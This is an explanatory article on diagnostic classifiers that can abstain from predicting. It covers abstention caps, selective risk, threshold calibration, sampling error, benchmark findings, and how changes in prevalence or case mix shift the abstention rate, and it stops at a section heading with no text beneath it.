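# Why a classifier's abstention rate changes on new patients, and how to evaluate classifiers that can refuse to predict

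## Classifiers that can answer "don't know"

A diagnostic classifier is a computer program that takes in data about a patient, such as a scan or a set of blood values, and returns a diagnosis. In the simplest case, the diagnosis is either that the patient has the disease or that they don't. Most classifiers give a diagnosis for every patient, even in doubtful cases. Some can also abstain, returning "uncertain" or "don't know" and leaving the patient to a doctor or a further test. Balsubramani (2015), in *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification*, compares this to a general practitioner who sees a patient with ambiguous symptoms and can either risk a wrong diagnosis or refer the patient to a specialist, which will almost certainly take extra time and resources.

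Researchers study such classifiers under the names "selective classification" and "classification with a reject option". A classifier's least confident answers tend to be wrong more often, so withholding them makes the rest more reliable. But someone has to deal with the patients who got no answer. While building the classifier, designers therefore often set an abstention cap, an upper limit (say 20%) on the share of patients it may leave without an answer. The classifier stays within the cap on the data its designers had, but may exceed it on later patients.

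### The prediction and the decision to answer

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) defines a selective classifier as a pair of functions, (f, g). The prediction function f takes a patient's data x and returns a diagnosis. The selection function g takes the same data and returns 1 if the classifier should answer with f(x), or 0 if it should abstain. (In the general definition, g can also return a value between 0 and 1, which is the probability of answering.) In the usual design, f computes a diagnosis for every patient, and g only determines whether the classifier reports it.

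Designers usually build g by putting a threshold on a confidence score. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) uses the highest probability that the classifier assigns to any possible diagnosis as the score. A patient with 93% on "disease" and 7% on "no disease" has a score of 0.93, and so does a patient with the two figures swapped. The designer picks a threshold t, and the classifier abstains whenever the score is below t, so a higher t means more abstentions.

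A low score of this kind signals ambiguity, meaning that some patients with similar data are sick and others are healthy. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this from novelty, where the patient is unlike anyone in the training data. A confidence threshold is a poor guard against novelty because a classifier can assign a very high probability to a diagnosis even for such a patient.

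Two numbers describe how a selective classifier performs. Coverage is the share of patients who get an answer:

$$\phi(g) = E[g(X)]$$

Here E stands for the average over the whole population of patients. The abstention rate is one minus the coverage. Selective risk is the error rate among the answered patients:

$$R(f,g) = \frac{E[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\phi(g)}$$

Y is the patient's true condition, and the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one. (Other losses are possible, such as a larger one for a missed disease.) On a finite group of patients, coverage is the fraction of patients who get an answer, and selective risk is the fraction of those answers that are wrong. Selective accuracy is one minus the selective risk.

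Coverage and selective risk should be read together, because a classifier that answers only for the easiest patient in every hundred could have a selective risk of zero and be useless. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) measured how error changes with coverage on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. An ordinary neural network got 6.79% of the photographs wrong when it had to answer for all of them. When it answered only if its highest probability passed a threshold, its error rate on the photographs it answered fell to 1.05% at 80% coverage and 0.42% at 70%. Most diagnoses are harder than classifying photographs of cats and trucks, so a hospital should not expect so large a gain from withholding a fifth of the answers.

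### Hospital A

Suppose designers build a classifier for Hospital A and cap its abstention rate at 20%. The hospital has 1,000 patients, 200 with the disease and 800 without it.

| Classifier's result | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 108 | 40 |
| Negative | 12 | 640 |
| Abstained | 80 | 120 |

The classifier abstains on 80 + 120 = 200 patients, so its abstention rate is 20%, exactly at the cap, and its coverage is 80%. Among the 800 patients it answers, it misclassifies 12 sick ones and 40 healthy ones, so its selective risk is 52/800, or 6.5%, and its selective accuracy is 93.5%. The bottom row shows that the classifier abstains on 40% of the sick patients but only 15% of the healthy ones, a difference that the overall rate of 20% does not show.

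Doctors describe a test by its sensitivity, the share of sick patients who test positive, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients who test negative. Each is calculated from one column of the table. When a test abstains on some patients, it isn't obvious whether to count them in the denominator. Sensitivity here depends on whether we include the 80 sick patients who got no answer.

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, here 200 in 1,000, or 20%. (The cap is also 20%, but the two numbers are unrelated.) Doctors need to know the prevalence, as well as the sensitivity and specificity, to judge how far to trust a result. Suppose a test answers everyone and has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. If half of 1,000 patients are sick, it gives 450 correct positives and 50 false ones, so 90% of positive results are right. If only 100 of the 1,000 are sick, it gives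 90 correct positives and 90 false ones, so only half of positive results are right. *Clinical use of biomarkers in the era of Alzheimer's disease treatments* applies the same reasoning to individual patients, stating that the probability of disease before the test should affect a clinician's confidence in the result.

### Training, threshold-setting and held-out patients

Designers need patient data for three steps, and good practice is to use different patients for each. They fit the prediction function on the training data, choose the threshold on a threshold-setting set (which many papers call a calibration set), and measure coverage and selective risk on held-out patients. The threshold-setting set has to be separate from the training data because a classifier is usually more confident about patients it was trained on, and a threshold that suits those patients will not suit others.

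A hospital can check a cap on the abstention rate by counting abstentions, without knowing which patients were sick, whereas checking an error rate requires the true diagnoses. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi, 2019) uses this practical advantage in a method that estimates the probability of disease from patients with known diagnoses, then sets the threshold for abstaining using patients without diagnoses.

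Held-out patients give a reliable estimate of a classifier's performance on similar patients, and they commonly come from the same hospital and years as the training data. In *Optimizing Abstaining Classifiers using ROC Analysis*, Pietraszek (2005) likewise states that thresholds that are optimal for one set of cases will do well on another if both sets are representative. This condition fails under distribution shift, when the patients, measurements or disease patterns in use differ from those in development.

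### A cost, a cap or an error limit

How high the threshold should be depends on what the hospital wants from the classifier, and researchers have stated the goal in three ways.

The oldest is to put a price on abstention. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, was concerned with machines that read printed characters, some of them too worn or smudged to make out. Every wrong reading has a cost, every refusal to read has a cost, and the best system is the one with the lowest expected total. With a cost ε for each abstention, the quantity to minimise is

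$$E[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X) + \varepsilon\,(1 - g(X))]$$

For each patient, the optimal classifier finds the diagnosis with the lowest expected loss and abstains if ε, the loss for abstaining, is lower. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0.1 for an abstention. The classifier should then abstain whenever its confidence is below 0.9, because its chance of being wrong is above 10%. With two possible diagnoses, the classifier gains nothing by abstaining if ε is 0.5 or more, since the likelier diagnosis is wrong at most half the time. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) added a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate of such an optimal classifier.

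In medicine, the two kinds of mistake are rarely equally harmful. Suppose we assign a loss of 10 to a missed disease, 1 to a false alarm and 0.5 to a referral. For a patient whose probability of disease is p, the expected loss is 10p for answering "healthy" and 1 − p for answering "sick". Answering "healthy" has a lower expected loss than a referral when p is below 5%, and answering "sick" does when p is above 50%. Between those cutoffs, the classifier should abstain and refer the patient. This range is not centered on 50%, so a patient with a 10% probability of disease goes to the specialist, while a patient with a 60% probability gets a diagnosis.

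This formulation suits a hospital that can measure mistakes and referrals in the same unit. An insurer that knows the price of a repeat scan and the average price of a wrong treatment might be able to do this, but often nobody can. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, point out that the two penalties may come in different physical units. It is hard to say, for example, how many minutes of a radiologist's time equal one missed tumour. A rough guess is not good enough, because, as Pietraszek observed in simulations, the assumed penalty for abstaining has a large effect on how many cases the classifier declines.

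An abstention cap avoids the question of price. The designer fixes the lowest acceptable coverage c, which is one minus the cap, and asks for the fewest errors among the answered patients:

$$\min R(f,g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \phi(g) \ge c$$

Chow had already treated a version of this in 1957, as the problem of minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate. This approach suits a clinic that can review only a limited number of referrals. Pietraszek derives the cap on abstentions from that limit, dividing the rate of manual review by the rate at which cases arrive. A clinic that tests 50 patients a day and has specialists for 10 reviews a day can set a cap of 10/50, or 20%. The calculation assumes a steady flow. If 80 patients come on a Monday, a classifier that abstains on 20% of them will send 16 to specialists who have time for 10.

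A classifier built this way normally abstains as often as the cap allows, because abstaining on the remaining patient it is most likely to misclassify lowers the error rate among the others. Hospital A's classifier abstained 200 times, the most allowed, so any increase would exceed the cap.

Blood tests for Alzheimer's disease have a recommended cap of this kind. They measure proteins associated with the disease, and many use two cutoffs. As Alzforum's *By Setting Standards, Experts Aim to Tame a Wild West* explains, a value above the upper cutoff is positive, a value below the lower one is negative, and a value in the "gray" zone between them calls for a brain scan or a spinal fluid test. An expert working group recommended that no more than 15 to 20% of results fall in that zone. In May 2025 the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, cleared the first blood test for use in diagnosing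 the disease. In a study of 499 people with cognitive impairment, fewer than 20% got an indeterminate result. Scans or spinal fluid tests confirmed 91.7% of the positive results and 97.3% of the negative ones. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, these two percentages depend on how common the disease was among the people in the study, because they are shares of test results rather than shares of patients with or without the disease. A test from Roche, whose clearance Kuntz (2026) reported in August 2026, also sorts patients into negative, intermediate and positive.

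The remaining option is to turn the cap around. The hospital fixes the highest error rate λ that it will accept among answered patients, and asks for as many answers as possible:

$$\max \phi(g) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(f,g) \le \lambda$$

This suits a hospital where doctors will act on the answer without checking it and the follow-up test is easy to get, so a wrong answer does more harm than a long queue. Pietraszek gives medicine as the natural field for it. The danger is that nothing limits how often the classifier abstains. *Cutting through the noise*, a review of Alzheimer's blood tests, describes a study that compared stricter and looser cutoffs. The strictest reached an accuracy of 92.7% but left 38.8% of participants needing a further test, about twice what the expert group would allow.

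A classifier can also meet a single limit on overall error while missing every sick patient. At a prevalence of 2%, one that calls everyone healthy is wrong about only 2% of patients. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, therefore set separate limits for errors on the sick and errors on the healthy, and minimise abstention under both. A classifier that must answer for everyone may be unable to meet two strict limits, because moving its cutoff to catch more of the sick also raises more false alarms. It can meet both by abstaining on patients with intermediate scores.

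The penalty for abstaining, the cap and the single error limit all lead to the same kind of classifier. Franc and colleagues proved that in each case an optimal classifier predicts the diagnosis with the lowest expected loss and abstains when that loss exceeds a threshold. (Patients exactly at the threshold may need a random draw.) The three approaches set the threshold differently. With a penalty for abstaining, the threshold equals the penalty and is the same for any group of patients. With a cap of 20%, the threshold is the value that separates the riskiest fifth of a particular population from the rest, so a population with more doubtful cases would need a different value. With an error limit, the threshold also depends on the population, because it depends on how many patients are at each level of risk.

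Shekhar and colleagues point out that, under a cap on abstentions, the designer cannot know the right threshold in advance and has to estimate it from data. The software at Hospital A therefore uses a threshold that produced 20% abstention on the patients its designers had. It will apply the same threshold to new patients, and it has no rule that keeps the rate at 20%.

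## How a cap is imposed in training, and why it slips even on similar patients

Designers can cap a classifier's abstention rate during training, by penalising it for abstaining too often, or afterwards, by choosing a threshold for its confidence scores. Either way, the rate on new patients can miss the cap, sometimes by ten percentage points or more, even if those patients come from the same population.

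### A penalty in the training loss

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, to reduce a loss, which is a single figure for how badly it does on the training data. Designers can impose a cap by adding a term to the loss that grows when the network abstains too often. SelectiveNet, the network that Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced in 2019, works this way. For each case it computes a prediction f(x) and a selection value g(x) between 0 and 1, and in use it answers only if g(x) is above 0.5. The loss for the pair is

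$$\mathcal{L}_{(f,g)} = \hat r(f,g \mid S_m) + \lambda \,\max\big(0,\; c - \hat\phi(g \mid S_m)\big)^2$$

S_m is the set of m training cases, r̂ is the selective risk on those cases, and φ̂ is the coverage on them. The target coverage is c, and λ sets how heavily a shortfall in coverage is penalized. The second term is zero when coverage is at least c and otherwise grows with the square of the shortfall. Geifman and El-Yaniv used λ = 32. With a 20% cap on abstention (c = 0.8), a network that answered 75% of the training cases would have a penalty of 32 × 0.05², or 0.08. At 79% coverage, the penalty would be 0.0032.

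Because the penalty is the square of the violation, small violations add almost nothing to the loss. Suppose that abstaining on one more case in every hundred would lower the selective risk by 0.002. Going slightly over the cap then reduces the total loss, until a further abstention would raise the penalty by as much as it lowers the risk. With λ = 32, that happens at a coverage of about 79.7%. A larger λ brings the coverage closer to 80%.

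Geifman and El-Yaniv also trained the network to classify every training case, through an extra output that they discarded after training. The full loss weights this task and the selective one equally. They explain that without the extra task, the network would concentrate on a fraction c of the training cases before it had learned useful features, and would tend to overfit to the wrong cases.

Another problem is that the loss measures coverage as the average of the g(x) values, while coverage in use is the share of cases with g(x) above 0.5. If g(x) were 0.8 for every patient, the average would be 80%, but the network would answer for all of them. Designers accept this mismatch because the usual training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly, and a count of abstentions changes only in whole numbers. Researchers call the smooth substitute a surrogate. *Constrained Nonconvex Stochastic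 Optimization with One Projection* (2026) uses surrogates to limit the error rate in each class for a classifier that can abstain. It states that meeting the surrogate limits in training does not guarantee that error rates on held-out cases will be within the limits.

Some surrogates overstate the abstention rate, which helps keep the true rate under the cap. In one method that Shekhar and colleagues tried, the classifier abstains when a selection score r is zero or less, and the surrogate counts each patient as max(0, 1 − r). This value is at least 1 for each patient the classifier abstains on and above zero for some patients it classifies. A classifier that keeps the surrogate below 20% will therefore abstain on fewer than 20% of those patients. On PIMA, a standard diabetes dataset, this method produced conservative classifiers.

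Designers can also turn the cap back into a penalty. *AbstainGNN* (2026), which classifies graphs (structures of linked points, such as molecules), converts a limit on coverage into a fixed penalty for each abstention. This resembles Chow's penalty for refusing to read a character, but the designer doesn't have to estimate how much harm an abstention does and can instead adjust the penalty until the abstention rate is acceptable.

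Shekhar and colleagues automated the search for an abstention penalty that meets the cap. Their algorithm starts with a penalty halfway between 0 and 0.5, trains a classifier with it, counts the classifier's abstentions on a separate set of patients without diagnoses, and adds a safety margin to the count. If the total is over the cap, the algorithm tries a higher penalty, and if the total is well under, a lower one. Each step halves the remaining range. On the PIMA data, the resulting abstention rates were very close to the cap.

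### A threshold at a percentile

A simpler method is to train an ordinary classifier and choose the threshold afterwards. For a cap of 20%, designers sort a group of patients by confidence score and set the threshold at the 20th percentile. With 200 patients, the threshold is the 41st-lowest score, and the classifier abstains on the 40 patients who score below it.

Tied scores can make the exact rate unreachable. If the patients ranked 30th to 50th all have a score of 0.85, a threshold of 0.85 leads to 29 abstentions, or 14.5%, and a slightly higher one leads to 50, or 25%. Shekhar and colleagues solve this by choosing randomly among the tied patients, but a hospital may not want to tell a patient that a random draw decided whether they got a diagnosis.

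More elaborate methods include the same kind of step. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses separate data to choose two thresholds together. One determines whether the classifier answers, and the other determines how many possible diagnoses it lists when it does, so a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain might get "A or B" instead of "A".

The percentile is easy to compute, but its value depends on which patients' scores the designers sort. They already have scores for the training patients, and using those means they don't have to set other patients aside.

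### Higher confidence on training cases

Training rewards a network for assigning a high probability to each training patient's correct diagnosis. A large network can do this partly by fitting details peculiar to those patients, including some unrelated to the disease. It then gives the training patients higher scores than new patients, so the 20th percentile of their scores is higher too. When the designers use that percentile as the threshold, more than 20% of new patients score below it.

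Geifman and El-Yaniv measured this on the CIFAR-10 photographs, using 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They set thresholds on the training scores of an ordinary network, taking its highest probability (the "softmax" score) as its confidence. They also tested SelectiveNet with its original cutoff of 0.5. Converted from coverage, the abstention rates on the test images were:

| Abstention cap | Softmax threshold set on training images | SelectiveNet |
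|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39.8% | 22.7% |
| 25% | 35.8% | 19.8% |
| 20% | 32.0% | 17.4% |
| 15% | 28.0% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 23.6% | 12.3% |
| 5% | 17.7% | 9.0% |

The ordinary network exceeded every cap, by 12 percentage points on average. The excess was roughly the same in points at each cap, so it was proportionally largest at the strictest one, where the network abstained more than three times as often as allowed. At the rate in the 20% row, a clinic that planned for 200 referrals per 1,000 patients would have 320. The training and test images came from the same collection, so a change in the kind of image can't explain the excess. Chance can't explain it either, because a percentile of 50,000 scores is very precise.

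SelectiveNet did better, missing the cap by 3.6 points on average. It abstained more than the two strictest caps allowed and less than the other caps allowed. Abstaining too little is also a loss if the clinic has specialists free. At the 30% cap, SelectiveNet could have withheld its answers for another 7% of the images, choosing those it was most likely to get wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv suggest that the high capacity of deep networks (their ability to fit complicated data) can amplify such misses. These networks date from 2019, and a hospital can't assume that its own classifier will miss by the same amount.

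The remedy was to set the threshold on separate images. This also works for SelectiveNet, where designers replace the cutoff of 0.5 with a percentile of the g(x) values from cases outside the training data.

Designers could instead correct the overconfidence itself, by rescaling the scores so that 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9 are right. This helps if the threshold is a fixed number such as 0.9, but it does little if the threshold is a percentile, because rescaling usually leaves the patients in the same order. The same fifth of them still score lowest, so the classifier abstains on the same people as before. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) makes a similar point about accuracy, finding that such rescaling has a limited effect on how well a selective classifier performs because it rarely changes which cases the classifier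 ranks as doubtful.

### A threshold from a limited number of patients

With a separate threshold-setting set, the scores are no longer too high on average, but the threshold can still be wrong by chance. The designers want the score below which 20% of the whole population falls, and they can only estimate it from the 20th percentile of, say, 200 patients' scores. If those patients happen to include many easy cases, the threshold will be too high, and the classifier will abstain too often for as long as the hospital uses it.

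The likely size of the error doesn't depend on the classifier, provided that tied scores are rare. For a cap p and n patients, the abstention rate in the population has a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For p = 0.2 and n = 200, this is 2.8 percentage points. If the designers then test the threshold on 200 other patients, sampling that second group adds variation, also with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The two variations are independent, so their standard deviations combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, giving the observed abstention rate a standard deviation of about 4 points. In roughly two out of three tests, the classifier will abstain on between 32 and 48 of the 200 patients. In about one out of twenty, it will abstain on fewer than 24 or more than 56.

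Testing more new patients averages out the variation among them, but it doesn't correct the error in the threshold. If 23% of the population falls below the threshold, the abstention rate will settle near 23%, and a larger test will only measure that rate more precisely.

Designers who want a guarantee can use a formula from Geifman and El-Yaniv. With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier's coverage in the population is within ε of the target, where

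$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. The table compares this guaranteed margin with the margin that would normally contain 95% of results for a 20% cap, which is 1.96 times the standard deviation given above.

| Patients in the threshold-setting set | Guaranteed margin | Usual margin at a 20% cap |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9.6 points | 5.5 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 2.5 points |
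| 5,000 | 1.9 points | 1.1 points |

Both margins shrink with the square root of n, so halving them takes four times as many patients. Rabanser and Papernot find the same dependence on n and recommend larger validation sets. These can be fairly easy to collect, since setting the threshold doesn't require diagnoses.

Geifman and El-Yaniv derive the formula from Hoeffding's inequality. Take a threshold that somebody fixed in advance, and let F be the share of the population below it and F̂ the share of the n patients below it. Hoeffding's inequality gives

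$$\Pr\big(|\hat F - F| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula. But the designers chose the threshold from the scores of these same n patients, so that exactly 20% would be below it, and Hoeffding's inequality does not cover a threshold chosen that way.

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the largest difference between F̂ and F over all thresholds, so it also applies to a threshold chosen after seeing the data. Its sharpest form, which Pascal Massart proved in 1990, gives the same bound, so the formula is correct even though the original argument for it was incomplete. The guaranteed margin is wider than the usual one partly because it covers every threshold.

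If Hospital A's designers set their threshold on the 1,000 patients in the table, the guarantee puts the long-run abstention rate between 15.7% and 24.3%. Since they aimed at exactly 20%, the chance that the true rate exceeds the cap is about one half. To guard against this, they could choose a threshold that leaves 157 of the 1,000 patients without an answer instead of 200, which would keep the long-run rate at or below 20% with at least 95% confidence. But 43 more patients would then get an answer, and the classifier is less sure about them than about the 800 it already answers.

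Shekhar and colleagues build such a safety margin into their main method, and prove that the classifier then stays within the cap with high probability. Their margin comes from a more general inequality and is much larger:

$$a_m = \sqrt{\frac{72 \ln(4m)}{m}}$$

Here m is the number of patients without diagnoses. For m = 1,000 the margin is 77 points, which is useless when the cap is 20%. Designers need more than 20,000 patients to bring the margin below 20 points and have a target abstention rate above zero. The proof is useful for showing what happens with enough data, but a hospital that needs a margin in practice should use the smaller margin.

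A limit for a subgroup is harder to keep, because only the patients in that subgroup count towards n. Hospital A has 200 sick patients, so a separate cap for them, with its own threshold, would have a guaranteed margin of 9.6 points instead of 4.3. The weather data in *Constrained Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with One Projection* are a more extreme case. The rarer class consists of rain rates above the 95th percentile, so a validation set of 400 observations should contain only about 20 of them. With 20 cases, each error changes the measured error rate by 5 points.

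### Keeping the model that happened to pass

Designers usually train several versions of a classifier, with different network sizes, learning rates and sets of measurements, and discard the ones that abstain too often. Some versions pass this check by luck, so the surviving version's abstention rate looks lower than it is.

Suppose the cap is 20% and a classifier would abstain on 25% of the population. In a check on 200 patients, it has about a 6% chance of abstaining on 40 or fewer and passing. If the designers try 20 such classifiers and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 70%. If one does, the designers would report a rate of 20% or less for a classifier whose real rate is 25%. In practice the chance is lower, because designers usually check all the classifiers on the same patients, so the classifiers tend to pass or fail together.

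The bias is strongest when many versions are close to the cap and the check uses few patients. It also affects accuracy if the designers keep the most accurate version that passes. The designers can avoid most of the problem by choosing the version first, then setting its threshold on patients not used to choose it. Ordinary sampling error remains, and they still need held-out patients to measure the final rate.

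### Eighteen methods on 44 data sets

The CIFAR-10 experiment covered one collection of photographs. In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) compared 18 methods on 44 data sets. Twenty of these contain images, including chest X-rays and blood cells, and 24 contain tabular data. They split each data set into 60% for training, 10% for setting thresholds, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. They set seven target coverages from 70% to 99%, which correspond to caps on abstention from 30% down to 1%.

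Sixteen of the methods, including SelectiveNet, set the threshold at a percentile of the scores from the separate 10%, or do something similar. The other two, SCROSS and AUCROSS, use cross-validation to avoid setting cases aside. They split the data into five parts, train a model on four, and score the fifth. They repeat this for each part, so every case gets a score from a model that wasn't trained on it.

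Pugnana and colleagues tuned most of the methods by trying 20 configurations and keeping the most accurate one whose coverage was within 5 points of the target. Selecting this way favours lucky results, though luck should matter less with a tolerance as loose as 5 points. They then drew 100 random samples from each test set and counted how often the coverage reached the target.

With no tolerance, the methods stayed within the cap between 39.9% and 56.5% of the time on tasks with two classes, depending on the method. But even a sound method would succeed only about half the time, because a threshold that aims at exactly 20% should go over about half the time by chance alone. When Pugnana and colleagues allowed an excess of 1 percentage point, the best method succeeded 88.7% of the time. With 2 points, the best reached 97.6%, and with 5 points, two methods always succeeded. On tasks with more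 than two classes, four methods never exceeded the cap by more than 2 points, and 14 of the 16 tested never exceeded it by more than 5.

These figures are close to what the sampling formulas predict. The data sets are fairly large, with a median of about 2,400 cases for setting the threshold. With twice as many test cases, the observed abstention rate at a 20% cap should have a standard deviation of about 1 point, so an excess of more than 2 points should be rare. If a hospital has only 200 patients for setting the threshold and 200 for testing, the standard deviation is about 4 points, and the rate could easily exceed the cap by more than 2 points.

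The success rates also understate how much the threshold would vary between different splits of the data. Training many networks takes a lot of computation, so Pugnana and colleagues split each data set only once and resampled only the test cases. All 100 samples therefore share the same threshold, and whether chance set it well or badly affects every one of them.

On two-class tasks, SCROSS had the highest success rate with no tolerance, 56.5%, yet Pugnana and colleagues name it as one of the two worst methods for keeping to the target. These findings can both be true if SCROSS misses the target less often than the other methods but by a wider margin. The detailed results partly support this. At a 20% cap, SCROSS abstained on 21.0% of cases in data from a bank's marketing campaign, the most of any method. On a collection of object images with 1,000 classes, it abstained on only 17.2%, while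 the other methods were within a point of 20%. Cross-validation would be expected to cause too little abstention, because the models that produce the scores learn from less data than the final model and are usually a little less confident, which makes the threshold too low for the final model. This doesn't explain the bank result, where SCROSS abstained too often. The published text may also contain an error.

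Pugnana and colleagues conclude that large violations of the cap are rare, though a few exceeded 10 points. Their test cases came from the same data sets as their training cases, except in a separate trial with images of random noise. The networks classified many of those images instead of abstaining. Even on similar cases, a good overall abstention rate can hide an imbalance between classes, since all but two of the methods abstained disproportionately on the rarer class.

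The benchmark also weakens the case for imposing the cap during training. In the 2019 experiments, after Geifman and El-Yaniv had corrected the thresholds, SelectiveNet got 0.86% of its answers wrong at 80% coverage on CIFAR-10, against 1.05% for the ordinary network. But across the benchmark's 44 data sets, SelectiveNet was significantly less accurate than the best methods at one or more target coverages. An ordinary network with a threshold on its highest probability was among the two most accurate methods, both on data sets with two classes and on those with more. A designer can therefore start with this simpler approach, and can later change the cap by changing the threshold, without retraining.

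Sampling can't explain the exceptions. On the bank data, all 18 methods abstained on between 19% and 21% of cases at a 20% cap. On a data set of similar size, which uses census records to predict high income, the ordinary network abstained on 31.1% at the same cap, while an ensemble of ten networks with a different confidence score abstained on only 5.2%. The threshold-setting set had about 4,900 people, enough to make a miss of even 2 points unlikely. The cause is unclear. Designers would have found the problem only by counting abstentions on held-out cases, because the percentile rule makes the rate match the cap on the threshold-setting set.

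## How a change of patients moves the abstention rate

When new patients differ from the patients used to develop the classifier, the abstention rate can rise or fall by much more than sampling error would explain. Research has given designers little help with this. Most methods for selective classification assume that the data in use have the same distribution as the training data (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024, *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*).

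Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, distinguish five kinds of shift:

| Kind of shift | What differs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | How common the disease is | Environment, how the hospital selects patients |
| Population | The patients' bodies and backgrounds | Age, diet, genetics |
| Manifestation | How the disease shows in those who have it | Anatomical signs |
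| Acquisition | How the hospital takes the measurement | Scanner, resolution, protocol |
| Annotation | Which diagnosis goes with the same findings | Grading scales, experience of the doctors |

Several kinds of shift can occur together. Castro and colleagues imagine a model developed on high-resolution brain scans of mostly older patients. If a clinic uses the model on younger patients and scans them with an ordinary scanner, there is both a population shift and an acquisition shift.

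### A change in prevalence

Let a(sick) be the share of sick patients on whom the classifier abstains, and a(healthy) the share of healthy ones. At Hospital A these are 40% and 15%. Suppose that a new hospital has a different prevalence, π′, but that its sick patients have the same range of findings as Hospital A's sick patients, and its healthy patients the same range as Hospital A's healthy ones. Castro and colleagues define prevalence shift this way. Since the threshold is fixed too, a(sick) and a(healthy) stay the same. Sick patients make up a share π′ of the total and healthy patients the rest, so the new abstention rate is

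$$r' = \pi'\,a(\text{sick}) + (1-\pi')\,a(\text{healthy})$$

Hospital B uses the same classifier on 1,000 patients, of whom 500 are sick. The formula gives 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 15%, or 27.5%.

| Classifier's result at Hospital B | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 270 | 25 |
| Negative | 30 | 400 |
| Abstained | 200 | 75 |

The classifier abstains on 275 patients, 75 more than the cap allows, because Hospital B has more of the patients on whom the classifier tends to abstain. The distribution of scores within each group has not changed.

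Subtracting the old rate r from the new one gives

$$r' - r = (\pi' - \pi)\,\big(a(\text{sick}) - a(\text{healthy})\big)$$

Here the prevalence rises by 30 points and the abstention rates for sick and healthy patients differ by 25 points, so the overall rate rises by 7.5 points. If the classifier abstained equally often on the sick and the healthy, prevalence would have no effect. A change in prevalence alone can't take this classifier's rate below 15%, its rate on healthy patients, or above 40%, its rate on sick patients. In a screening programme where 5% of people are sick, the rate would fall to 16.25%.

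Pugnana and colleagues often found a larger imbalance between classes than this. On seven data sets in which the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the cases, 11 of the 18 methods had less than half the rarer class's overall share among the cases they answered at a 30% cap, so they abstained on roughly 65% or more of that class. Such a classifier would be much more sensitive to prevalence than Hospital A's.

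The classifier's selective risk also rises, from 6.5% at Hospital A to 55/725, or 7.6%, at Hospital B. When it answers, it correctly classifies about 90% of sick patients and 94% of healthy ones at both hospitals, but sick patients make up a larger share of the patients it answers for at Hospital B. The reliability of positive and negative results changes more. Positive results are right 73% of the time at Hospital A and 92% at Hospital B, while the share of negative results that are wrong rises from 1.8% to 7.0%.

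The confidence scores are also inaccurate at Hospital B. Moving from a prevalence of 20% to one of 50% multiplies every patient's odds of disease by four. Suppose the classifier's probabilities were accurate at Hospital A, and it gives a patient a 10% probability of disease. At Hospital B the true probability is 31%, so a "healthy" prediction with a stated confidence of 90% has only a 69% chance of being correct. A patient with a stated probability of 60% seems doubtful but has an 86% chance of being sick. The fixed threshold therefore no longer selects the most doubtful patients, even if the hospital has room for all 275 referrals.

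### More borderline patients

Two hospitals can have the same prevalence but different case mixes, meaning different balances of borderline and clear-cut patients. The abstention rates among sick and healthy patients, a(sick) and a(healthy), then differ between the hospitals.

Suppose that 100 of Hospital A's sick patients have early disease and 100 have advanced disease, and that the classifier abstains on 60 of the early cases and 20 of the advanced ones. Another hospital also has 200 sick patients in 1,000, but 150 of them have early disease. There the classifier would abstain on 90 early cases and 10 advanced ones. If it also abstained on 120 healthy patients, as at Hospital A, its overall abstention rate would be 22%. If only 50 of the sick patients had early disease, the rate would be 18%.

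Even with the extra abstentions, the classifier's error rate on the cases it answers rises when more patients are hard to classify. Suppose that Hospital A's 12 missed patients are 10 of the 40 early cases that the classifier answers and 2 of the 80 advanced ones. With 150 early cases, it would answer 60 of them and miss 15, along with one advanced case. Adding the 40 false alarms gives 56 errors in 780 answers, a selective risk of 7.2% instead of 6.5%.

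A change of patients does less harm if the mix of findings changes but each finding still indicates the same probability of disease. Older patients, for example, might have doubtful scans more often. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate and its threshold is 0.85, every patient it diagnoses has at most a 15% chance of a wrong diagnosis, whatever the mix. The abstention rate may exceed the cap, but only because more cases are uncertain, which is what the classifier is meant to detect. Castro and colleagues say that a model remains valid under such a population shift unless it is too simple to have learned the relation between findings and disease properly, or the new patients are of a kind missing from the training data.

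A dataset's mix of cases can differ from a clinic's because of how researchers collected the data. Castro and colleagues describe a collection of skin photographs with diagnoses from biopsies. Doctors take a biopsy only if a lesion looks suspicious, so the collection contains few obviously harmless lesions. If designers set the abstention threshold on these photographs and a clinic then uses the classifier on every mole, the abstention rate will probably fall because more of the moles will be obviously harmless.

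### A new scanner or assay

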